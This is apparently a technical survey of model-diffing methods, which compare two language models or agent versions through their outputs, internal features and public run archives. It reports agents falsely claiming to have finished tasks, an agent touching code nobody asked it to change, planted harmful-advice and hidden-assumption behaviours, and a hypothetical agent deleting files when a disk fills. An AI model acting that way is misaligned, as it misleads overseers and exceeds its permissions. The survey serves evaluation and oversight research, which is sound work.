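Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, give two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and keep one reply from each model. Their language-model pipeline then works as follows:

1. A language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
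2. Software replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder, turns each difference into a text embedding and groups similar ones. Without the placeholder, "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" might land in separate groups, and each group would look like a consistent finding.
3. The language model summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
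4. The majority of the differences in a group decides which model the hypothesis names. If less than 65% of them point to the same model, the software discards the group.
5. A language model acting as judge reads each hypothesis alongside each pair of replies, and decides which reply fits it better or that neither does. The judge doesn't know which model wrote which reply, and the order is random. The pipeline drops hypotheses that these verdicts contradict.

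The 65% rule is a weak filter for small groups. If each of 20 differences were equally likely to point to either model, at least 13 would point to the same one about 26% of the time. The pipeline therefore depends on the judge to remove chance patterns, but the judge's first check uses the same replies that suggested the hypotheses.

### Comparing features inside a reader model

The alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a table in the text.

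Two models can be compared without access to their internal activity by passing their replies through a third model, the reader, which has a sparse autoencoder attached. Kempf and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. For each of the autoencoder's features, they computed the share of each model's replies that activated it at least once. A feature for tables would become a candidate if, for example, it were active in 14% of the new model's replies and 1% of the old one's. A language model then relabelled the candidates from examples and summarised them as 40 hypotheses.

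Kempf and colleagues changed an earlier version of this method by giving the reader the prompt as well as the reply. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

### How the two methods compared

To see whether the hypotheses held beyond the original prompts, Kempf and colleagues had the judge apply them to another 500. They define the frequency and accuracy of a hypothesis $h$ as

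$$f(h)=\frac{n_{+}+n_{-}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h)=\frac{n_{+}}{n_{+}+n_{-}}$$

where $n$ is the number of new prompts, $n_+$ the number on which the judge picked the model named in the hypothesis, and $n_-$ the number on which the judge picked the other model. One hypothesis, that a retrained model gives shorter answers, had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. The judge found a difference in length on 413 of the 500 prompts and picked the retrained model on about 389 of them.

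Earlier work combined a behaviour's frequency and accuracy into one score, $f(h)\,(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h)-1)$. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. For someone checking a release, the first could be a serious rare fault and the second is close to noise, so it makes sense to report frequency and accuracy separately.

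The comparison covered three pairs of models. Two pairs each consisted of a small open model and a copy with a planted behaviour, and the third was the stable and preview releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Criterion | How Kempf and colleagues measured it | Language-model pipeline | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | share of hypotheses the judge confirmed on the original prompts | usually higher | usually lower |
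| Frequency | share of new prompts where the behaviour appeared | 0 to 100%, widely spread | 0 to 100%, widely spread |
| Accuracy, planted behaviours | share of those prompts with the right model | above 87% on average | above 87% on average |
| Accuracy, Gemini releases | as above | 63.4% on average | 72.3% on average |
| Interestingness | average rating by three language models, 1 to 5 | between 1.8 and 2.7 | between 1.8 and 2.7 |
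| Abstraction | average rating by three language models, 1 to 5 | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

The two methods differ most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses are. Both found that the preview release of Gemini used more tables. The pipeline's hypothesis was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the sparse autoencoder's was about the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table in plain text. The first is more useful to a reader, but the second is easier to check with a few lines of code. Kempf and colleagues ran such a check and found tables in 0.7% of the stable release's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. Mathematical notation also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1%.

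The accuracy figures for Gemini are much less impressive. The language-model pipeline's hypotheses averaged 63.4%, while a judge picking at random would average 50%. The Gemini pair, two releases of the same product, is also the pair most like two versions of a deployed agent. The study didn't compare any model with itself, so it doesn't directly measure how many hypotheses the methods would produce from chance alone.

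Both methods found one of the planted behaviours, harmful advice. Researchers had trained a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful advice more generally. The pipeline's hypothesis about dangerous advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language-model pipeline also found that the copy's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. The other method missed this very large change, which suggests that a list of features active somewhere in a text is a poor guide to properties of the text as a whole.

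### The behaviour that neither method found

The other planted behaviour was a hidden assumption that the user is a woman. Researchers had trained it into a copy of Gemma 2 9B, and it shows when someone asks "What should I wear to a wedding?". Neither method found it. Both correctly reported that the copy's replies were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, but these changes were side effects of the training.

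To find out why, Kempf and colleagues had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out an assumption about the user's gender. Only 57 were good candidates. Many requests, such as a question about a programming error, offer no opportunity for such an assumption to show.

Few prompts were suitable, and the behaviour was rare even on those. The researchers drew 200 replies from each model to each of the 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of either model's replies were written as if the user were female, and the rate was slightly higher in the original model. A larger set of 513 promising prompts gave a similar result. The behaviour seems to appear reliably only on prompts much like those the model's trainers had in mind, which ordinary requests almost never resemble.

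The judge was also inconsistent. Two replies about packing for Morocco contained almost the same phrase recommending modest dress "especially for women", but the judge labelled only one of them as assuming a female user. So even a suitable prompt set might have produced an unclear result.

An agent version could have the same kind of hidden difference. If a new version deletes files only when a disk is nearly full, and none of the test tasks involves a nearly full disk, no method based on its outputs from those tasks will find the change.

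### Testing each hypothesis on new prompts

A search through many replies will find some patterns that are due to chance, and checking those patterns against the same replies will tend to confirm them. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) avoid this by forming hypotheses from one part of the data and testing them on another.

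One method groups prompts by topic, then splits each group into two sets, keeping all replies to a prompt in the same set. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from the first set and writes one hypothesis about how the two models being compared differ. A second language model receives that hypothesis and single replies from the other set, with no labels showing which model wrote them. It scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it fits one model or the other. If the hypothesis describes a real difference, replies from the two compared models should receive different scores.

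A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, gives each hypothesis a p-value. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then limits the expected share of discoveries that are false to 5%.

One test of how often the method recovers a known change compared a Gemini model with the same model instructed to adopt a persona. The test covered 36 personas, with four trials each, and counted only hypotheses from the 35 groups of prompts about other traits. In all 144 trials, at least one validated hypothesis described the persona. On average, 65% of the groups produced such a hypothesis.

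On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a validated hypothesis, so about a third of the validated hypotheses did not name the planted trait. Most of these described a related but vaguer trait. They may still have been true, but a reader who saw only one of them could misunderstand what had changed.

Pope and colleagues then tried three real changes, each to a Llama model. One model had been retrained on another model's reasoning, one had ten edited facts, and one had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of validated hypotheses for three sets of prompts.

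| Change to the model | Personality and attitudes (135 tested) | Text completions (50 tested) | Common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Some of the edited facts were about places such as Tirana, the capital of Albania. After the edits, the model often mentioned Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test of the same traits, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, showed almost no change.

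The model trained to forget Harry Potter provides a partial check on false alarms. None of the 135 hypotheses about its personality passed, so the procedure doesn't accept every hypothesis a language model proposes. But the same model gave more blank or wrong answers when completing text about particular people and things, a side effect of the training that someone using only the personality prompts would have missed.

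A validated hypothesis can still be partly wrong, because many hypotheses combine several claims, for example that one model reasons step by step, mentions its limits as an AI and values transparency. If the step-by-step style alone is enough to tell the models apart, the whole hypothesis passes the test even if the other claims are false. Pope and colleagues also produce a summary of recurring themes, which is easier to read, but they statistically test only the hypotheses. An analyst who wants to act on a particular claim should test it separately.

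### Limiting false discoveries while the search continues

Pope and colleagues fix their hypotheses before testing them. Researchers who instead keep searching as results come in can use those results to decide which hypotheses need more data, but ordinary p-values are no longer valid if someone keeps collecting data until a result looks good. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called DISCO. It looks for patterns in one model, such as the dishes for which the model writes longer recipes in French than in English, but the same statistics could apply to a difference between two models.

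DISCO measures evidence with e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesised behaviour does not exist, so a large value is evidence that it does. It resembles the money a gambler holds after starting with one dollar and betting that the behaviour is real. One way to convert a p-value is

$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes beforehand. With $\kappa=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. If a second round of new queries also gives 0.01, the analyst may multiply the two e-values to get 25. The product is still a valid e-value even if the first result was the reason for running the second round.

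The search goes as follows:

1. A language model proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. It queries the target model, and a statistical test on the replies gives a p-value.
3. The software converts the p-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running e-value.
4. Testing of a hypothesis stops once its e-value reaches a set maximum (50 in the main experiments) or after a set number of rounds (three).
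5. When the query budget runs out, the software ranks the $K$ hypotheses by e-value and accepts the top $k$, choosing the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$\frac{k\,E_{(k)}}{K}\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Here $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value and $\alpha$ is the false discovery rate the analyst will tolerate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the three largest e-values among ten tested hypotheses are 60, 55 and 30. The condition then requires $k\,E_{(k)}$ to be at least 100. The products are 60, 110 and 90, so the software accepts the first two hypotheses.

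Earlier procedures required the analyst to state the maximum number of hypotheses before starting. If the analyst had allowed for 20 in this example, the threshold would have been 200 and neither hypothesis would have passed. DISCO uses the number actually tested and adjusts $\alpha$ slightly to keep the guarantee valid. For the guarantee to hold, the language model that chooses the next hypothesis may receive only a rough measure of how strong the evidence is so far, not the replies themselves. Madras and colleagues also ran a variant without this restriction, which has a weaker guarantee.

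They compared DISCO with several simpler methods on two text tasks and three image tasks, giving each method the same query budget. To check each reported behaviour, they queried the target model 100 more times and counted the behaviour as replicated if the new p-value was at most 0.05. Because real but small effects can fail this check, they also estimated the false discovery rate from the whole set of new p-values. The table gives averages per search, with $\alpha$ at 10% for the last four rows.

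| Method | Text: reported | Text: replicated | Text: estimated false share | Images: reported | Images: replicated | Images: estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| asking the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% | 8.1 | 3.6 | 67% |
| agent that investigates freely | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| the same agent, with a final e-value test | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
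| e-values with a preset maximum of hypotheses | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0% |
| accepting any hypothesis above a fixed e-value | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |

The second row shows the risk of running an automated search without a statistical test. The agent could choose its own queries and keep notes, but between a quarter and a half of its findings were probably false. DISCO reported about as many behaviours, and nearly all of them replicated. Accepting every hypothesis above a fixed e-value did slightly better than DISCO on text and also had a very low error rate, but this method doesn't guarantee control of the false discovery rate. Most of the practical benefit seems to come from testing each idea on new data, and DISCO's refinements add less.

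DISCO also struggled on one image task, which was to find out when a model can draw the mirror image of a pattern. It reported 1.1 behaviours per search, compared with 13.3 on a task about left-handed and right-handed people. A guarantee about errors doesn't help if the language model suggests nothing useful to test.

Using this method to compare two agent versions would require querying both and testing hypotheses of the form "the new version does this more often than the old one". It would also be expensive. At 30 queries per round, as in the paper's simulations, testing 50 hypotheses once takes 1,500 replies. That is affordable when the replies are recipes, but much less so when they are agent runs of several hundred thousand tokens each.

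### Agents that write their own prompts

Methods that rely on a fixed set of prompts will miss any difference those prompts don't bring out. Researchers at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents" that choose what to ask. Each agent starts from one of 50 seed prompts, such as a request for a haiku, and has ten turns to send new prompts to the two models being compared. It can request up to five replies per prompt from each model. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical, try to disprove its own ideas, and report that it found no difference if the evidence is weak.

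The researchers ran 50 such investigations for each of three pairs of Gemini models, and most ended with a finding. A language model then selected the most interesting findings. When asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro always used one algorithm and Gemini 3 Pro always used another. Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to add suicide helplines when refusing questions about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash could write a sentence of exactly 41 characters, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do. In stories about a brave person of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne.

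A thousand ordinary requests might include only one or two of these prompts, and perhaps only one reply to each. An agent that notices something odd can ask ten variations of the same question and find out where the difference stops. Comparing with a second model also helps. When the researchers planted subtle changes, such as replies about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code, the diffing agents almost always did better than similar agents that saw only one model.

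The agents were better at finding what had changed in a model's behavior than at identifying which prompts triggered the change. In one test, a model used an unusual indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported the indentation but not the link to animals. In another, a model switched to British spelling when the prompt contained spelling errors. None of the seed prompts contained spelling errors, and one agent reported an unrelated finding about whether the model calls itself Gemini. Seed prompts still affect what an agent finds, even when it is free to explore beyond them.

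The 1,000 WildChat prompts resemble real use, so the share of replies with tables indicates roughly how often users would see them. The finding about 41 characters came from adaptive prompts, so it doesn't show how often users would notice the change. An analyst also can't repeat the adaptive search on a later version and compare the totals, because the next agent will ask different questions. The practical solution is to turn each finding into a fixed test and run it on every version.

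The same agent proposes hypotheses and checks them, often with five replies at a time. Google DeepMind reports that the agents seldom found differences between identical models, and expects that using separate agents for the two steps would reduce such errors further. The high error rates of the freely investigating agent in Madras and colleagues' experiments are another reason to separate the steps, although that agent had different instructions and tasks.

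Google DeepMind also tested its agents on the Gemma model that assumes a female user, and they missed the behaviour too. They found instead that the model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer pointed out that it was an AI. The researchers blame the model, because its training changed much more than the intended behaviour. That is fair, but the method is also partly responsible, because each investigation ends when the agent has validated one difference, and shorter answers are visible whatever the agent asks. If a new agent version writes less on every task, that difference could hide a rarer and more important change in the same way. One remedy would be to tell the agents in later investigations what earlier ones found, so that they look for something else.

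### Comparing models from the inside

A tendency that rarely shows in a model's replies may still be visible in its internal activity. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool for comparing the internal activity of two models, including models with different architectures, where it isn't obvious what in one model corresponds to what in the other.

The tool builds on the crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features for both models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to match up features even when one model has no equivalent, so it misses features that are new. Anthropic's version has one section for shared features and separate sections for features that belong to only one model. The researchers then test a feature by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing it while the model writes and seeing how the text changes.

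Researchers found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, which had no counterpart in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. In Llama they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the feature may play little part in the model's normal answers. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature only in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

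The results were fairly stable over five repetitions of the method, with the Chinese Communist Party feature turning up in all five and the American one in four. But a single comparison can produce thousands of features found in only one model, and Anthropic expects only a small fraction of them to matter. The tool doesn't show where a feature came from, so it can't distinguish a deliberate choice by the developer from an accident of the training data. Anthropic had not yet applied it to frontier models.

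The tool also needs access to the models' internal activity, which companies rarely give to customers. Because it compares models, it would not help explain a change caused by a different system prompt or a new set of tools. Its demonstrations so far concern replies to single prompts.

### Applying the same procedure to whole runs

A language model can look for patterns across whole agent runs, even though the runs are usually too long to put side by side and ask it for differences. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, used this approach to write harder tasks for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. For each of 200 programs, they recorded several runs of existing tasks. Another agent analysed these runs to work out why some tasks had low success rates and to note common kinds of failure, then wrote new tasks based on what it found.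 Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that its analysis was imperfect, but the new tasks were much harder.

Agents in their experiments commonly failed by stopping early and claiming to have finished. To catch this, the researchers had a separate model judge from a run's screenshots whether the task was complete. They withheld the agent's written reasoning because they found that it biased the model's judgement. Withholding it may also be worthwhile when a language model labels runs from two versions.

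Counting how often a pattern occurs takes a few more steps. A language model can summarise each run, look for recurring patterns in batches of summaries, and merge similar patterns. It can then check which runs contain each one. For example, such an analysis might find that agents saved their work in 50% of 700 successful runs and 30% of 2,300 failed ones.

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that 20-point gap would be about 16 to 24 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gap doesn't establish that saving a file causes success. An agent that gets stuck early has nothing to save, so saving may only be a sign of progress. Some tasks may also ask for a saved file while others end with something on the screen.

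This example compares successes with failures, not one version with another. The procedure would be much the same with version labels in place of outcomes, but the analyst would need to separate differences between versions from differences between successes and failures. If a new version passes more often, its runs will probably also show more saving, even if its habits haven't changed on tasks that both versions complete.

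Suppose two versions of the coding agent each attempt the same 200 tasks once. A language model reads paired summaries for 100 of the tasks and proposes ten hypotheses, one of which is that the new version more often submits its work without testing the last edit. The analyst then checks all ten on the other 100 tasks, using a labelling model whose input doesn't show which version produced each run. If the new version alone skipped the final test on 24 tasks and the old version alone skipped it on 7, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.003, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten hypotheses. The analyst has to split the data by task because two runs of the same task can share a pattern unrelated to the version.

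Summaries make this practical but can leave out the detail that matters. The summary "the agent fixed the bug and all tests passed" could describe a run in which the agent also rewrote code nobody asked it to touch. It is therefore safer to use summaries only to propose hypotheses, and to check those hypotheses against the full logs. Many hypotheses, including the one about the final test, can be checked without a language model because the event stream records the order of edits and tests.

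*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) also works with whole runs. Its software, AutoTraceGT, draws on grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand. It produces a codebook that lists and defines behaviours, and a language model then marks which of them occur in each run. A regression relates these marks to failure in three sets of runs. Failed runs more often contained broad rewrites, assumptions the agent never checked, and tests too superficial to reproduce the original fault.

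Unlike a list of paired differences, a codebook gives the analyst definitions to apply to every later version. But a codebook derived only from the old version's runs may have no entry for a behavior that first appears in the new version. Deriving the codebook from both versions' runs together, and doing so again whenever a new version appears, would reduce that risk. The analyst would then need to relabel the old runs too, so that both versions' counts use the same definitions.

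## What public archives of agent runs show

New runs are expensive, and a model can't be run again once its provider withdraws it. Public archives avoid both problems. Teams that submit an agent to a benchmark's leaderboard often publish its logs, so anyone can study hundreds of thousands of runs by models released over several years.

The drawback of these archives is that nobody assigned the models to the scaffolds at random. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) gives the example of a study by Majgaonkar and colleagues that compared runs of two scaffolds, OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Prometheus with DeepSeek-V3. A difference between those runs could come from the scaffold or the model. The study also found that failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones, but a scaffold can shorten runs by stopping the agent early or limiting its steps.

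Researchers can try to remove the scaffold's effect statistically, or look for parts of an archive where the scaffold or the model stays the same.

### The A-B-D study

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took the statistical approach in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, using a method they call A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data). They gathered 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks and sorted the tasks into 12 categories, such as software repair, web browsing, dialogue and science. They then removed runs by specialised or partly trained models, runs in scaffolds they couldn't identify, very short runs, and models that appeared in only one task category. Finally, they drew at most 30 runs from each remaining combination of model, task category and scaffold, balancing successes and failures where they could. This left 27,803 runs from 80 models and 50 scaffolds.

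The limit of 30 keeps the largest collections from outweighing the rest. Even so, about half of the final sample (14,296 runs) comes from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks fall into several of the 12 categories.

Zhao and colleagues described each run with 318 features. Of these, 211 use the ten groups of Act-ONOMY, the classification scheme described earlier. They record how often each group occurs, which groups appear in the same step, which groups follow one another, and where in the run each group appears. The other 107 come from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty. The researchers removed code, file paths and similar material from the text before using LIWC-22.

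### Adjusting for the task and the scaffold

For each feature, the researchers fitted a linear mixed-effects model:

$$x_r = b + T_{\text{task}} + S_{\text{scaffold}} + L_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_r$$

- $x_r$ is the feature's value in run $r$, such as the share of its labels that are planning.
- $b$ is a baseline value.
- $T_{\text{task}}$ is the amount that the run's task category adds or subtracts.
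- $S_{\text{scaffold}}$ is the amount that its scaffold adds or subtracts.
- $L_{\text{model}}$ is the amount that its language model adds or subtracts. The method treats these amounts as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero.
- $\varepsilon_r$ is the remainder, also normally distributed around zero, which includes the variation between runs of one model in the same scaffold and task category.

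They then subtracted the estimated effects of task and scaffold from each run, and added back the average of those effects over all runs, $A$, to keep the overall mean unchanged:

$$\text{adjusted } x_r = x_r - \hat T_{\text{task}} - \hat S_{\text{scaffold}} + A$$

Suppose planning makes up 30% of the labels in a run whose scaffold requires a written plan. If the scaffold adds 12 percentage points, the task category adds 3, and the average effect over all runs is 5, the adjusted share is 30 − 12 − 3 + 5 = 20%.

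The term $L_{\text{model}}$ matters when one model supplies most of a scaffold's runs. Without it, the calculation would count that model's habits as an effect of the scaffold and subtract them. The researchers discarded runs from any scaffold that had runs from only one model, because the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's in that case.

The adjustment assumes that a scaffold shifts every model by the same amount. The prompt with a target number of tool calls is an exception, since it suited Claude models but not Gemini or Grok. A single value of $S_{\text{scaffold}}$ can't capture that difference, so part of the scaffold's effect stays in the adjusted values and looks like a property of the model.

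### From 318 features to six factors

Zhao and colleagues applied three filters in turn to select features that reflect the model rather than a few odd runs or one kind of task.

| Filter | What they computed | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| stability | agreement between two random halves of a model's runs in a task category | 0.7 | 179 |
| consistency across tasks | average correlation between models' values in one task category and in another | 0.3 | 118 |
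| discrimination between models | share of the variance that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

To measure stability, they correlated the averages of the two halves across all combinations of model and task category. Averages from half a sample are noisier than averages from the whole, so they corrected the correlation $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.54 between halves becomes about 0.70 after this correction, which is enough to pass.

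Discrimination is the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The share of planning labels scored 0.24, so 76% of its remaining variance lies between runs of the same model. The highest score was 0.49, for use of the word "we". Even for the features that passed, a single run is weak evidence about the model, although averages over many runs can separate models well.

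Many of the 79 features rise and fall together. For example, models that use more articles also tend to use more pronouns. Factor analysis replaces such groups of features with a few underlying scales. The researchers analysed the surviving 31 Act-ONOMY and 48 word features separately, and kept only factors stronger than those that random data would produce. The first two factors in the table come from the Act-ONOMY features, and the other four from the word features.

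| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Correlation with release date | Correlation with task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| planful | states its next move at almost every step | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| deliberate | analyses each result before acting | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| talkative | writes full sentences instead of terse notes | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| responsible | writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −0.68 | −0.31 |
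| energetic | narrates its own checking, with remarks such as "Great" | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| absolutist | uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | −0.06 | −0.11 |

The researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task category each time, to see whether the factors depended on one kind of task. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared in every repeat. The word features gave four factors in only six of the 12 repeats, and the absolutist factor was the least stable.

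### What the names mean

The factor names can mislead. A model scores high on "responsible" if it uses many polite and social words and seldom writes "I" or expresses certainty. The score doesn't measure whether the model stays within its permissions, admits mistakes or avoids damage. An agent that deleted the wrong files would still raise its model's score if it described the work in polite, social language. The correlation of −0.68 therefore shows that newer models write less like a collaborator addressing a colleague, but it is not evidence that they act less responsibly. "Talkative" can also mislead, because it measures the form of sentences, not their number.

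The "Planful" factor measures plans that appear in the log. Zhao and colleagues analysed a model's reasoning only where the log contained it, so a model whose provider withholds its reasoning could look less planful than it is. This may partly explain why almost every OpenAI model scored below average on this factor.

The labels behind the planful and deliberate factors are also weak. GPT-OSS-120B assigned them, and the researchers compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning. GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 of the steps as planning, and the person labelled 11. A labelling model can keep making the same mistake, so a feature may pass the stability filter without measuring what its name suggests. The four factors from word counts don't have this problem.

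### Trends across model generations

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the newer style comes from agentic post-training, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks with tools. They think this training favours terse work that follows a plan over the conversational style of earlier models. This is plausible, but the correlations don't test it, because the study doesn't measure how much of this training each model received, and training data, scaffolds and providers' policies on showing reasoning changed over the same period. Comparing copies of one model with and without the training would test the explanation.

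The researchers also say that planfulness directly aids success, but their only evidence is a correlation across models, and newer models are better at many things besides planning. The success figures are raw averages, so they also depend on how hard each model's tasks were.

A correlation over all models can also reflect which companies released models at which time. As a rough check, the study's published scores show how the factors changed within one model family. A score of zero is the average model, and one unit is a standard deviation.

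| Model | Planful | Responsible | Energetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.43 | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.34 | −0.68 | −0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.68 | −0.78 | −1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 3.23 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 | −1.25 | 0.58 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.86 | 0.93 | −2.22 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.72 | −0.57 | −1.97 |
| GLM-4.6 | 1.11 | −0.48 | 1.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.10 | −1.01 | −1.38 |

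The energetic score fell substantially in all four families, making its decline the most convincing general trend. Planfulness rose in the Claude and Kimi models, stayed level in the GLM models, and fell and then recovered in the GPT models. The responsible score dropped sharply after GPT-4o but hardly changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the overall correlation of −0.68 comes from a few old models with extreme scores, including the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.33.

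Claude Opus 4.5 appears under two names, one with a date and one without, which allows a check of the adjustment. The names probably refer to the same model, in which case their adjusted scores should be nearly equal, but they differ by 0.66 on planfulness, 0.70 on the energetic factor and 3.04 on the absolutist factor. The adjustment probably didn't remove all the effects of different tasks and scaffolds, so a gap of half a unit between two successive models may not reflect a difference between the models themselves.

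### The same tasks in the same scaffold

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) needed less adjustment in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. They studied 143,209 runs from the public archive of SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent software faults. Of the 111 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on Python tasks, 107 use the same general scaffold. To compare model generations more closely, they used 110 tasks that every model had attempted five times.

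| Claude Opus version | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| File reads that print a chosen range of lines with `sed -n` | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| Test commands in quiet mode (`pytest -q`) | 22.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The later versions requested less text at a time, but they didn't consistently take fewer steps. Among the GPT models, the number of tool calls fell from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Making fewer calls doesn't necessarily mean doing less work, because one call can contain several operations. GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its recognised edits through short Python programs, each of which can change many lines.

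The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, can change the number of calls per run more than a new model does. Raising it from medium to extra high increased GPT-5.5's calls per run from 24.2 to 43.4, a larger change than between any two successive versions in either family. The Opus figures come from high effort and the GPT figures from medium, so they show trends within each family but don't allow a fair comparison between the two. If an archive doesn't record the effort setting, readers could mistake a change of setting for a change of model.

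Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of models that shared a scaffold and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They used six measures, including the number of tool calls, the share of exploration and the number of tests. In 58 pairs, the models differed significantly on at least three of them. When they split one model's repeated runs in half, the two halves differed that much in only 0.78% of splits, so variation within a version can't explain the result. However, the two models in a pair may have solved different tasks, which could account for some of the differences.

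Gupta and colleagues ran 38 models in their own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same success rate on SWE-bench Verified but behaved differently. Opus relied increasingly on the repository's existing tests in the second half of a run, while Gemini wrote its own tests for almost the whole run and ran the existing ones only near the end. Gemini's backtracking also peaked at about three times the level of Opus's.

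### Five types of run

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, asked whether findings about behaviour hold across scaffolds. They collected 64,380 public runs on SWE-bench Verified from 126 configurations, each pairing one model with one of 43 scaffolds. They summarised each configuration with 16 features, covering the mix of actions, their timing, errors and repetition, and grouped similar configurations into five types.

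| Type of run | Configurations | Median turns | Share of exploration in the first quarter | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, exploring throughout | 24 | 44 | 18% | 42.1% |
| moderate and iterative | 21 | 37 | 42% | 57.6% |
| broad and varied | 48 | 40 | 34% | 49.8% |
| short and linear | 8 | 10 | 32% | 42.1% |
| short, exploring first | 25 | 14 | 96% | 46.3% |

The boundaries between the types are partly a choice. A standard measure of how well the groups separate slightly favoured four groups, but the researchers chose five to keep two kinds of short run apart.

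The same scaffold can produce different types of run with different models. Ma and colleagues studied runs of 33 models in mini-swe-agent, a small scaffold whose agent works through shell commands. Weaker models gave short, simple runs, while stronger ones explored for more than 40 turns. A team that upgrades the model in an unchanged scaffold may therefore see a different type of run as well as a different success rate. But mini-swe-agent went from version 0.0.0 to 1.17.2 over the period, and newer models may have run in newer versions. Ma and colleagues therefore used nine models that had all run in version 1.0.0 as their main baseline.

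The analysis also covered three models that each appeared in six to eight scaffolds. With the model fixed, the scaffold typically accounted for 33% to 78% of the variance in the mix of actions, depending on the model. The archive can't show which part of the scaffold mattered.

### Signals that change meaning

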